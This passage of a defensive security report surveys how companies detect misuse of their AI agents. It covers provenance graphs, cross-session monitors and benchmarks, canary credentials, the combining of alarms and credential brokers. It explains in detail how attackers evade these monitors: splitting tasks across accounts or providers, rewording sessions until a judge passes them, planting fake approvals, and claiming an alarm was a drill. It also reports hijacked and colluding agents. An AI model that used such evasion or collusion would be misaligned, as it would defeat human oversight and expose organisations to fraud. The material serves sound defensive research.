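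When the same language model read the raw logs without the graph, its recall fell from 76% to 21% and its precision from 96.5% to 23%. This is good evidence that joining the records helps, at least in scenarios that the researchers designed.

Cai and colleagues also tested AScope on 645 recorded AgentDojo sessions, which had no operating-system records. AScope and Meta's AlignmentCheck each caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks, but AScope flagged 22.7% of the remaining sessions, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. Those sessions contained failed attacks, so these rates are weak evidence of how often either tool would raise false alarms in ordinary work. The results suggest that AScope loses much of its advantage when it can't check what happened on the computer.

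AScope also gives up some of the graph's ability to connect distant events. It ranks each path by adding up the risk of its events, and earlier events can count for less:

score = sum of (risk of event × γ^(time before the last event))

With a γ of 0.9 per hour, an event from 24 hours earlier would count for about 8% of its original risk. A language model reviews only the highest-ranked paths, so a slow attack might never reach it. Setting γ to 1 would remove the fading, but old harmless events would then also count in full.

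Speed also limits AScope, which took between 52 and 197 seconds to analyse one scenario, depending on the model. At the faster rate, a million log entries would take about seven hours, and a busy company's operating-system logs would contain far more entries. The company could instead follow only the data that matters most, such as credentials and suppliers' bank details.

In the four-agent fraud, provenance would connect the last two steps. The third agent takes an account number from an email and writes it to the supplier database, and the invoice agent later reads it from there. If the company keeps that history, it can find out before paying that the account number came from a stranger. The first two steps are harder to connect to the later ones. The fraudster uses them to learn which suppliers have large orders and which managers are away, then writes a convincing email based on the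 answers. The company's records don't show what happened between the answers leaving and the email arriving.

### Which records belong to the same actor?

All of these methods depend on knowing which actions belong to which agent. If the company's 200 agents share one service account, T-Ron's rule will count them as a single agent and never reach three. A graph will show one point with no links, and averaging will hide a compromised agent's behaviour among that of the others.

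If an agent gets a new identity each time it starts, its actions can look like those of several agents. For example, if a fault makes a coding agent restart three times in a minute, T-Ron's rule could count it as three agents and raise an alarm. In a graph, every link from the restarted agent would look new. An attacker can exploit this by opening a new account for each request, so that no account has enough history to compare with another.

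The company therefore needs one identifier that stays with an agent and another for each run, along with the principal and the delegation chain, and it needs to verify them all. According to T-Ron's documentation, the program that forwards a call supplies the agent's name as plain text. T-Ron rejects unknown names by default, but a program controlled by an attacker could supply the name of a permitted agent. *xaidr*, another open-source monitor, records whichever principal the application supplies without checking a token. According to its documentation, a monitor inside one agent can't detect an attack split across two, and detecting one requires a separate system to store and compare their records.

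Verified names don't show who controls an account. Two accounts may share an internet address because one person owns both, or because their owners work in the same office. A shared payment card or a reused secret key is better evidence that one person controls both, though either could have been stolen. Recording how strong each connection is is safer than merging the accounts permanently, because a mistaken merger would affect every later comparison.

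Agents' actions are harder to tie together when a task crosses services run by different companies. Obsidian Security, which sells monitoring software, describes a task that starts in Microsoft Copilot Studio, passes through the automation service n8n and changes a record in Salesforce. Each service keeps its own logs and identifies users in its own way, so each administrator sees only one part of the task. The company that owns the agents can still ask for all three logs.

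Nobody can see all the requests when an attacker spreads work over several AI providers. If the attacker splits twelve requests equally among six providers, each receives two, which is too few to trigger a threshold of three. The victim may be able to connect the resulting attacks on its own network, but it can't see the requests used to prepare them. The providers would have to compare records, which they may be unwilling or legally unable to do.

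### The privacy cost

Joining records reveals things about people that the separate records do not. An employee might ask one agent about sick leave, another about a pension and a third about their notice period. Each request is unremarkable, but together they suggest that the employee is ill and thinking of leaving. Someone investigating a possible attack could learn such things about many innocent colleagues.

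The methods differ in the data they need. T-Ron's rule keeps an agent's name and the time of a call for one minute. SynchroTrap needs accounts, times and objects, but not the text of messages. Provenance tracking may need messages and file contents. Cai and colleagues advise companies to collect as little as possible, restrict access to the logs and keep people involved in responding to alerts.

A company could replace names with codes before comparing records, and let investigators look up the names only after an alarm. This would stop casual browsing, but a person's pattern of work can still identify them. Companies that exchange records could hash email addresses, but someone could guess addresses, hash them and look for matches, as with a stolen password file.

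Catching slower attacks also requires keeping records for longer. If an attacker waits three weeks between steps, the company has to store at least three weeks of everyone's activity to connect them. It could keep full records for a few days and then keep only rare events, such as changes to bank accounts and uses of administrative tools. That would preserve the change to supplier 4417's account, but probably not the request about which managers were on leave.

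## How well do monitors that look across sessions and accounts work?

Counting rules and graphs mostly ignore the content of requests. Two studies from spring 2026 tested monitors in which a language model reads requests from several sessions and decides whether together they amount to misuse. Both studies cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign whose operators split it into small jobs, as an attack that can't be detected from any single session.

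### Clustering requests by meaning

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor for AI providers, whose attackers can divide a task among many accounts. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An ordinary one-session monitor stops here.
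2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, which is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares these numbers with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests, from all accounts. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The monitor keeps a list of suspicious entries for each cluster, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by score.
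5. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries, and allows or refuses it.

A request reaches the fifth step if it scored high, but not high enough for the monitor to refuse it outright, or if its cluster has collected enough evidence. The monitor measures that evidence by adding up the cluster's few highest scores, and it also requires several earlier entries above a minimum score.

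Suppose the monitor adds the top three scores and the threshold is 1.2 (both numbers are invented). Three requests from three accounts score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. None would cause a refusal alone, but they total 1.35, so the language model reviews them together. A cluster of 5,000 routine requests that each score 0.1 totals only 0.3. If the monitor added every score, the routine cluster would total 500 and trigger a review just because of its size.

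The clusters also keep the monitor fast. With 100,000 earlier conversations in 2,000 clusters, a new request needs 2,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of conversations again would take about five billion.

The instructions for the fifth step tell the model to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. They also tell it not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities, since people who fix vulnerabilities also mention them.

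### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on 50 hacking tasks, each divided among accounts, which they hid among recordings of ordinary coding and web agents. In each task, gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, assigned the parts to GPT-5.2 agents. Both their monitor and the one-session monitor they compared it with used GPT-4.1 mini for all judging.

These models are old for this field. When the study came out in May 2026, its version of GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, was more than a year old, and GPT-5.2 was about five months old. A newer judge might recognise more attacks, but newer attacking agents might leave fewer traces, so the results could shift either way.

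Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses something. The last column of the table shows how many conversations out of a million benign ones would include a refusal at that rate.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged per million |
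|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 10 | One session | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | One session | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Across accounts, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |
| 100 | One session, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |

The monitor that looked across accounts did better than the one-session monitor at every setting. The cleanest comparison is at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, where it caught about five more of the 50 campaigns, a gain of 10.8 percentage points in recall. At 85% recall, it flagged fewer than half as many benign conversations as the one-session monitor.

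False alarms are still a serious problem. If traffic contained a million benign conversations and ten campaigns, the monitor at its stricter setting would catch six or seven of the campaigns and flag 14,700 of the benign conversations, or about 2,200 for each campaign caught. This monitor also refuses requests as they arrive, so each false alarm interrupts a customer's work.

Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so the test does not show how well the monitor would work in real traffic. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The recall figures in the table don't show this clearly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. There is good reason to expect it, though, because more harmless requests will land in the same clusters as the attack.

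The one-session monitor caught the divided task 55% to 75% of the time in this test. In an earlier test in the same study, a one-session monitor caught it only about 20% of the time at modest false-positive rates. One possible reason for the difference is that a single refusal anywhere in a campaign now counts as a catch. A refusal in one account might not stop the others, so an attacker could finish the rest of the task even after the campaign is counted as caught.

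### How quickly it caught them

Brown and colleagues measure time to detection as the number of harmful steps the agents take before the monitor flags one. With a hundred benign conversations for each attack conversation, time to detection was 37.2 steps for the one-session monitor and 25.4 for theirs, about a third less. But part of this gain counts their monitor's higher recall a second time, because they score a missed campaign as if the monitor had caught it at the very end. In this comparison, their monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns, up from 68.3% for the one-session monitor.

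A delay of 25 steps may also be too long, especially for a fraud that needs only one payment.

The monitor adds little delay for about 99% of requests, because they need only the first score, the embedding and the comparison with the clusters. The remaining 1% wait while the language model reads the collected evidence. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be about 10,000 requests.

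### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Unlike a real attacker, they could see every suspicion score and cluster assignment. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again.

They found two weaknesses. First, an attacker could spread related parts of a task across neighbouring clusters by describing them in different words, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues then had the monitor draw on a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious entries.

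Some attackers tried to mislead the language model that reviews the evidence, for example by planting fake approvals in text it would read. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of getting through, an attacker who made four would probably succeed at least once. But repeated attempts give the monitor more evidence, so later ones should be less likely to succeed.

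The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the attacker split a task within a single conversation. With so few sessions, the true miss rate could still be about 12%.

Brown and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that the monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules in a single conversation. People who write jailbreaks try many variants, often under new user names, and the variants are similar enough to fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

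Some of the attackers also co-wrote the paper, and they attacked successive versions of the monitor, so the 82% may not apply to the final version. Brown and colleagues conclude that their approach does not solve distributed misuse. An attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the parts of a task can still complete some of it.

### Twenty-six attacks and seven policies

An AI provider has to work out which accounts belong together. A company that runs its own agents usually knows whose sessions are whose, and its harder problem is judging whether those sessions pose a threat. Azarafrooz (2026) studied this second problem in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, using a benchmark called CSTM-Bench.

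Each scenario in the benchmark has one agent with a short written policy stating what it may do and must never do. Whether a request is a violation depends on the policy. Reading a server's configuration, for example, is normal for an agent that manages software deployments but not for a customer-support assistant, whose policy forbids revealing internal systems. The benchmark has seven policies, including ones for a financial adviser, a code reviewer and an office assistant that summarises mail.

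The 26 attack types combine harmless-looking sessions in three main ways:

- In escalation, each session goes a little further than the one before. A "slow-drip" prompt injection delivers one fragment of an instruction at a time.
- In composition, the sessions look unrelated and form an attack only together. A "mosaic" attack reconstructs a company's internal structure from many innocent questions.
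- In laundering, a harmless step hides where something came from. An agent reads a password in one session, summarises it as ordinary prose in another, and sends out the summary in a third.

Some scenarios also attack the model that reviews the transcripts. In some of these, each message looks like a normal request, but the messages form an instruction to the reviewer once the monitoring software joins the transcripts. Others end with a message that claims the earlier sessions were an authorised drill and asks the reviewer to withdraw the alarm. Azarafrooz counts it as a miss if the reviewer agrees, because attackers could otherwise cancel alarms about their own attacks.

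CSTM-Bench contains two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set has 26 attacks, one of each type, and 28 benign scenarios. Half of the benign scenarios are routine work. The other 14 look like attacks but are harmless, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more approval request.

In the original set, every attack contains at least one session that a language model can recognise as a violation without seeing the others. For the reworded set, Azarafrooz had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite those sessions. Claude had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses, and made up to six attempts per session to get a version past a judge that reads one session at a time. After the rewriting, the judge flagged nothing in 12 of the 26 attacks. The benign scenarios are identical in both sets.

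### One session, the whole log or a ranked memory

Azarafrooz compared three designs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In the first, the judge reviews each session separately, and the monitor raises an alarm if any session is judged to violate the policy. In the second, the judge reads every message from every session in one long prompt, in chronological order, and gives a single verdict. In the third, the judge also gives a single verdict but sees only a ranked memory of up to 50 entries.

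To build the memory, a language model first writes example messages that comply with the agent's policy. The software embeds them and works out where compliant messages usually lie. It then measures each new message's surprise, which is its distance from those examples, adjusted for how widely they spread:

weight = max(0, surprise − threshold)

The threshold is the level that 90% of the compliant examples stay below. A message with a weight of zero never enters the memory. If the memory exceeds 50 entries, the software merges two that are close in meaning, with the heavier one's text first. The judge reads the entries from heaviest to lightest. No language model chooses what to keep, so persuasive wording can't get a message left out of the memory.

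| Design | Attacks caught, original set | Attacks caught, reworded set | False alarms on routine work | False alarms on attack-shaped work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Ranked memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Judging each session alone caught everything in the original set but also flagged 12 of the 28 benign scenarios. The ranked memory caught nearly as much, with three false alarms. It also performed best after the rewording.

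### Why reading everything did not help

The whole-log design gave the judge all the evidence, but its recall fell from 88% to 50% on the reworded set. Even the longest log filled less than 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's context window, so the judge did not run out of space.

Azarafrooz gives two explanations. One is that the reworded sessions present each step as approved work, such as a scheduled test or a compliance exercise, and the judge accepted these claims whether it read the sessions together or one at a time. The file names and addresses were still there, but the judge interpreted them as part of the approved work.

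The other explanation is dilution, in which the harmless sessions make the suspicious ones harder to notice. In six attacks, the judge flagged at least one session when it read that session alone, but raised no alarm when it read the whole log. It has to give one verdict on the whole log, and a few odd sessions among dozens of apparently authorised ones can look like minor irregularities in routine work. The ranked memory, which leaves out most of the routine messages, caught five of these six.

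With the whole log, the judge caught five of the 12 attacks in which no single session looked wrong, including one that gathers credentials step by step and one that plants a backdoor in a software package. In these five attacks, the same concrete details recurred across sessions, so the judge could connect the sessions despite the rewording.

All three designs missed five of the reworded attacks. Three of these resemble the fraud split across the company's four agents. One exploits financial transactions, another passes work through subordinate agents to hide its origin, and in the third, several agents collude without saying so. Both cross-session designs had already missed the collusion attack in the original set.

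### How far to trust the ranked memory's lead

With 26 attacks, the ranked memory's true recall on similar reworded attacks could be from about 54% to 86%, and the whole log's from 32% to 68%. Comparing the two attack by attack gives a sharper test. Their results differed on eight of the reworded attacks, and the ranked memory was right on seven of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. This suggests that the ranked memory is better but doesn't establish it, and Azarafrooz advises readers to treat all his numbers as showing only a direction.

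The cause of the lead is also unclear. The attack scenarios contain between 22 and 40 messages each, so a memory with room for 50 should never have filled up. The test therefore shows the benefit of dropping unsurprising messages and sorting the rest, but gives little evidence of how a memory of fixed size would cope with thousands of sessions, when it would constantly have to merge entries. The judge also received different instructions with the ranked memory than with the whole log, and Azarafrooz leaves open how much of the lead came from that difference.

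Claude Opus rewrote the sessions to get past the one-session judge, but it did not also try to evade the ranked memory by making them unsurprising. The softer wording still pushed one attack's key messages out of the ranking, so the monitor missed that attack with the ranked memory but caught it with the whole log. An attacker who targeted the ranking directly would probably get more attacks past the monitor.

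Claude models did the judging and the rewriting, so another company's models might be harder or easier to fool. Azarafrooz used untuned first drafts for all the prompts. He works for Intrinsec AI, which has published a plugin based on much the same ranking method, so he has an interest in the result. He also tested a commercial ranker but did not report its numbers. The code is not public, but the scenarios are, so other researchers can check the comparison.

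The benchmark's headline score can be misleading. It combines detection with a measure of how stable the memory's contents are, because a stable memory takes less computation to process. The whole-log method has no such memory and gets full marks for stability by default, which puts it ahead of the ranked memory on the original set, 0.868 to 0.775. Azarafrooz acknowledges that this part of the comparison is an artefact. He also defines "precision" as one minus the false-positive rate, rather than the usual share of alarms that are real.

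### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that evidence from other sessions exposes some attacks that a one-session monitor misses. Both also got their best results by selecting a small amount of evidence for a language model to judge. Brown and colleagues' monitor picks the most suspicious entries in a cluster, and Azarafrooz's memory keeps the messages that fit the policy worst.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites two other studies that support this. In one, by Arike and colleagues, monitors often did better when they saw less. In the other, Hills and colleagues had an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Showing the monitor more history did not reveal the task, but tracking suspicion as it built up did.

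The two studies' recall figures, 73% for the ranked memory and 66% for clustering, measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the ranked memory works better.

| | Brown and colleagues | Azarafrooz |
|---|---|---|
| Which sessions belong together | The monitor has to find out | The benchmark groups them in advance |
| What counts as a catch | Refusing one harmful request in a campaign | A correct verdict on a whole scenario |
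| What counts as a false alarm | A refusal in one benign conversation | An alarm on a benign scenario of many sessions |
| Benign material for each attack | 10 or 100 conversations per attack conversation | About one scenario |
| Judge | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Timing | Counts the harmful steps before detection | Judges finished scenarios |

The most important difference is whether the monitor has to find the related activity itself. Azarafrooz's judge receives a bundle of sessions that either contains an attack or doesn't, whereas Brown and colleagues' monitor first has to pick the related requests out of everyone's traffic. A monitor could be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other.

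Both designs would probably miss the four-agent fraud, although nobody has tested them on it. Clustering by meaning might group the supplier list, the change of bank details and the payment, since all three concern suppliers, but the question about which managers are on leave would fall in a different cluster. The supplier cluster would also hold thousands of routine requests, and the steps of the fraud would probably score no higher than those. The ranked memory discards messages that fit an agent's policy, and each step of the fraud fits the policy of the agent that carries it out. The change of bank details is the step most likely to stand out.

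### A later and harder test

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Brown and colleagues' monitor alongside other defences. They collected 91 harmful tasks that divide into harmless-looking parts, and 11,393 benign requests for the same parts. They required each defence to block no more than 1% of those benign requests and no more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

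Their version of the monitor blocked nothing, so every attack succeeded, because the procedure that set its thresholds found no useful setting within the two limits. The other defences either stopped very few attacks or exceeded the limits.

Sun and colleagues did not replicate Brown and colleagues' setup exactly. They used a much smaller judge, with two billion parameters, and a different embedding model. They also counted blocked requests, while Brown and colleagues counted conversations, so the two studies' false-positive limits can't be compared directly.

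The more important difference is the benign traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, so the parts of an attack resembled each other more than most of the surrounding traffic. In the later test, innocent users ask for exactly the same things as the attacker. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.97 at separating these requests from unrelated traffic, but 0.50 at separating the attacker's requests from innocent users' requests for the same things. The small judge gave nearly the same score to everything in that second comparison. A better judge might have given more varied scores, but they would not necessarily have separated the two groups any better.

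Sun and colleagues argue that changing the judge would not remove the difficulty. Three accounts might each ask for one part of a harmful task. They could belong to three strangers who each keep their own answer, or to one attacker who combines the answers elsewhere. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor that relies on those records must treat the cases alike. It must either block both and turn away innocent users, or allow both and let the attack through.

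The argument holds only if innocent users ask for the same parts as the attacker and arrive in the same way. If they use established accounts and the attacker always uses new ones, a monitor can treat account age as a clue. Sun and colleagues find that this can work well against an attacker who tries once, but that the protection largely disappears if the attacker can try again after a refusal. How often real users' requests overlap with the parts of an attack is unknown, and the study can't settle this because its traffic was built for the experiment.

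The attackers in Brown and colleagues' red-team exercise reused the same material under different names, which suggests that many attackers are less careful than this argument assumes. A provider can expect a clustering monitor to catch attackers who reuse material, but should not rely on it to catch more careful ones.

For stronger protection, Sun and colleagues recommend using evidence from outside the requests themselves. A provider could link accounts by payment details, make new accounts harder to open, or limit what users can do with the answers. A company that runs its own agents has an advantage because outsiders can't add new agents at will. It still has to judge whether its agents' actions are harmful, and the missed attacks in CSTM-Bench suggest this remains difficult.

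### Newer benchmarks

Researchers have started to build larger tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) introduces one, *SkillRelayBench*, with 270 attack cases, about ten times as many as each set in CSTM-Bench. In each case, one session leaves behind a file, note or database entry that a malicious add-on uses in the next. The benchmark covers a narrower range of attacks because each case has only two malicious add-ons.

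Pramod and colleagues test when a monitor raises an alarm, which most tests ignore. They built about 6,200 transcripts and marked a window in each harmful one, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completes the attacker's goal. An alarm counts only if it falls inside the window, because an earlier alarm interrupts work that is still harmless and a later one can't prevent the damage.

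The study tested 17 monitor set-ups. Some separated divided tasks from benign ones very well overall, scoring 0.95 on the same scale from guessing to perfect, but all were poor at raising the alarm at the right time. Each task was divided within a single conversation, which the monitor could read in full. Getting the timing right across accounts should be harder, because the monitor also has to find the other parts of the task.

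A company that adopts any of these monitors will need to measure the false-positive rate again on its own traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) warns security teams not to assume that a detector tested on one benchmark will work on their agents and tools. Resetting the threshold can reduce alarms to a number that staff can handle, but it won't improve how well the detector ranks real attacks above harmless work.

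## How should the three kinds of alarm be combined and acted on?

None of the three methods can detect all four kinds of misuse. The table gives the reason in each case.

| Misuse | Canary credentials | Mismatch checks | Cross-agent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft | Only if the thief tries a canary. A thief with one working key may never need another | Only if the payment service does the checking, because a thief doesn't go through the agent's software | Only if the thief uses several keys, or the service's log contains payments that the agent's log lacks |
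| Prompt injection | Only if the hidden text sends the agent looking for credentials | Yes, because the action departs from the request | Only if the same text reaches several agents |
| Overreach | Only if a decoy lies where the agent looks for more access | Yes, because the action exceeds the agent's recorded limits | No, unless several agents overreach together |
| Task splitting | No, because each agent can work with its own key | No, because each action fits its agent's task | Only if the steps share data, a target or similar wording |

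"Yes" means the misuse leaves the kind of trace the method is meant to detect. A real detector may still miss that trace, and a mismatch check also needs a true and specific request.

If a doctored invoice makes one agent misuse its own payment key, the company has only the mismatch check to detect it. For the four-agent fraud, it has only correlation, which has the weakest evidence behind it. More canaries would not help with either attack.

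### Alerting when any detector fires

The simplest way to combine the methods is to raise an alarm whenever any of them does. As an example with invented figures, suppose the company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which about one is malicious, and its detectors perform as follows:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall divided by false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 |
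| Mismatch check | 50% | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Correlation | 20% | 1 in 200 | 40 |

If the detectors err independently, a malicious session has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% chance of escaping all three, so the combined recall is 80%, well above that of any single detector. But combining them also adds up their false alarms. The mismatch check produces about 100 a day, correlation about 50, and the canaries one every ten days. Staff would have to review roughly 150 false alarms a day to find less than one real case.

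The 80% combined recall is also optimistic. If the detectors tend to miss the same sessions, it could be as low as 50%, no better than the canary or the mismatch check alone.

### Weighing the evidence

The company can instead ask how much each alarm should change its estimate that a session is malicious. The last column of the table, called the likelihood ratio, measures this. A ratio of 50 means that an alarm is 50 times as likely in a malicious session as in a legitimate one. For independent detectors,

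odds after the alarms = prior odds × the likelihood ratio of each alarm

chance of misuse = odds / (1 + odds)

The prior odds that a session is compromised are 1 to 10,000 here. If the mismatch check and the correlation detector both fire on the same session, the odds become 1/10,000 × 50 × 40 = 0.2, a probability of about 17%. A canary alarm alone gives odds of 1/10,000 × 50,000 = 5, a probability of about 83%. A mismatch alarm alone gives a probability of 0.5%.

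These results count only the detectors that fired. A detector that does not fire also changes the odds of compromise, multiplying them by (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate). If the other two detectors fire but the canary does not, the chance of compromise falls from 17% to 9%. If only the canary fires, the chance falls from 83% to 67%.

The canary's ratio is high because legitimate sessions almost never set it off. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, Hartman goes further and calls an agent's use of a canary an "immediate and unambiguous indicator of compromise". Ghifiardi, whose tests included a legitimate agent that used a canary, prefers "high-signal but not conclusive". The table shows how much the strength of this evidence depends on how often legitimate agents do so.

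| Legitimate sessions that use a canary | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misuse after a canary alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 5% |

At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a canary alarm is weaker evidence than the mismatch and correlation alarms together. The company can keep some canary alarms more useful by tracking separate figures for different kinds. For example, a request from an unknown outside address remains strong evidence even if the company's agents often pick up decoys on their own machines, because that behavior can't account for the request.

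Multiplying the ratios also overstates the chance of misuse when one harmless event sets off two detectors. Suppose a real supplier changes banks and thirty agents try to record the new account. The mismatch check fires because nobody asked for the change, and the correlation detector fires because thirty agents entered the same number. The second alarm adds little evidence of misuse, and to measure how much, the company should look only at sessions that the mismatch check has already flagged. If the correlation detector fires on 20% of the malicious ones and 10% of the legitimate ones, its ratio for those sessions is 2 instead of 40, and the chance of misuse after both alarms is about 1%, not 17%.

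### Matching the response to the evidence

A cheap, reversible response needs less evidence than an expensive one. A step is worth taking when

odds of misuse > cost of taking it wrongly / loss it would prevent

If suspending the invoice agent for 15 minutes costs €50 in delayed work and might prevent a €9,400 fraud, the threshold is about 0.005. The mismatch and correlation alarms together, at 0.2, are far above it. Replacing every secret on the agent's server might cost €2,000, which raises the threshold to about 0.21. The company should therefore wait for a canary alarm or further evidence before taking that step.

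Ghifiardi recommends responses that are reversible and limited to one client, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiments. Hartman proposes an automatic response to a canary alarm that revokes all of the agent's active credentials, alerts the security team and quarantines the agent's sessions. A company could start with the short block and move to the full response once someone has looked at the alarm. For the invoice agent, the steps might be:

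1. **Suspend the agent's access.** The company blocks new tool calls from this agent but leaves the other 199 running.
2. **Preserve the records.** Staff copy the agent's context, its tool calls and the documents it read before anyone restarts it. They also save the state of the defence itself, because a gateway like Ghifiardi's keeps its list of blocked clients only in memory.
3. **Revoke its tokens.** This includes any tokens that the agent exchanged for others or passed to another agent.
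4. **Replace the real secrets near the decoy.** A list of these secrets, made in advance, helps here, since a single overlooked credential let intruders into Grafana Labs in 2026.
5. **Trace the other readers.** If a doctored invoice misled this agent, the company searches its logs for other agents that opened the same file or received text from it, and holds their pending payments.

How much each step matters depends on the alarm. Replacing secrets is urgent after a canary alarm but does little about an invoice that only changed an account number. After a correlation alarm, suspending every agent in the group could stop a lot of legitimate work. In the four-agent fraud, the company could instead hold payments to supplier 4417 while someone calls the supplier.

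AWS advises companies to write down in advance how they will investigate coordination alarms, who will take over if the first responder can't resolve them, and what staff may shut off. It also warns against keeping alerts about unusual service requests separate from agent coordination logs, because investigators then can't tell which job a request belonged to.

Attackers can exploit automatic suspension to disrupt work. An attacker who used hidden text to get thirty agents to try a canary could halt the work of all thirty. Authenticating the alarm does not prevent this, because the agents really did use the canary. Keeping suspensions short limits the disruption, and so would capping how many agents the software may suspend without a person's approval.

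### Token lifetime and shared accounts

Ghifiardi's gateway could refuse an attacker within a third of a second because every request passed through it. Many services work differently. Kasselman and colleagues explain that a service can check a self-contained token's signature and expiry time itself, or query the system that issued the token to confirm it is still valid. Querying the issuer lets a revocation take effect at once but adds a query to each request. A service that checks only the token itself will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

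If tokens last an hour and alarms arrive at random times, a revoked token works for another 30 minutes on average at a service that accepts tokens until they expire. An attacker making three requests a second could make 5,400 requests in that time. With 60-second tokens, the averages fall to 30 seconds and 90 requests. Kasselman and colleagues describe short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation for this reason. They also advise against fixed API keys, which are usually long-lived and hard to replace. An attacker can still make a fraudulent payment within 30 seconds, so the company also needs a check before the payment.

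Shared accounts make the response less precise. If all 200 agents use one service account, cancelling its key stops all of them, and staff will hesitate to do that on a 17% chance. Blocking a network address also blocks every program that shares it, and Ghifiardi lists this as an obstacle to using the gateway in production.

Revoking tokens by user can also stop too much. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way for a security tool to request that all of a user's existing tokens be revoked, so that the user must log in again. That suits a case where a thief has logged in as the head of accounts. But if a doctored invoice has misled just one of her agents, it would also interrupt her own work and her other agents.

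### A credential broker

A credential broker holds the real credentials and gives agents temporary access for each task. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes splitting the broker into two parts. One part decides whether to grant a request but can't access the credentials, while the other can access them but acts only on signed approvals. An intruder who takes over either part doesn't automatically control the other.

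For the invoice agent, the broker would work like this:

1. The agent proves its identity and asks for permission to create a payment for a given task.
2. The decision part compares the agent, the service and the requested access with the company's policy and the agent's usual behaviour. It approves the request, refuses it or sends it to a person.
3. The delivery part fetches the real payment credential from a vault and uses it to obtain a token limited to this kind of action, valid for perhaps 60 seconds.
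4. The agent pays the invoice with the token, which then expires. The agent can't renew it and has to make a new request for the next task.
5. The broker records the request, the decision and the token in a log that neither part can alter.

The agent also gives a reason for its request, but the component that makes the decision must ignore that reason, because a compromised agent could write a persuasive one. Only investigators should use it.

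If a service can't issue short-lived tokens, the broker can forward each request itself and add the real credential, so the agent never holds it. This gives the company the most control, but it slows every request and stops work if the broker fails. As a last resort, the broker can hand the agent the real credential and cancel it afterwards, which Hartman discourages.

The broker's log also makes key theft easier to detect. If the payment service records a payment for which the broker issued no token, somebody has bypassed the broker. The broker also tracks which agent holds each token, so it can cut off the invoice agent alone, even when all requests reach the service under the same company account.

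In his SANS article, Hartman describes an agent that reads system metrics from AWS, queries a database, opens support tickets and sends Slack messages. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials. If a broker issues the credentials instead, an attacker who takes over the agent while it reads the metrics gets a read-only token that lasts less than a minute. Hartman says the attacker can't move on to the other three services because the credentials for them don't exist yet.

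This is too optimistic, because the hijacked agent still has its genuine identity and can ask the broker for the next credential. His own draft lists the danger that a compromised agent will shape its requests to get automatic approval. The invoice agent's fraudulent payment might also get through, because creating payments is that agent's job. The broker would stop the payment only if its policy covered the recipient's account, and the draft lets each company decide how finely to limit access.

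A broker also creates a risk by gathering many credentials in one place. Hartman's main example of this danger is LiteLLM, software that holds companies' keys for AI providers. In March 2026, attackers added a credential-stealing program to it, and the theft affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. His design reduces the risk by separating decisions from credentials and erasing each credential from memory after use, but he accepts that an intruder in the delivery part could catch credentials before they are erased. The company also has to block agents' direct routes to the services, or a compromised agent can bypass the broker with a key it finds elsewhere.

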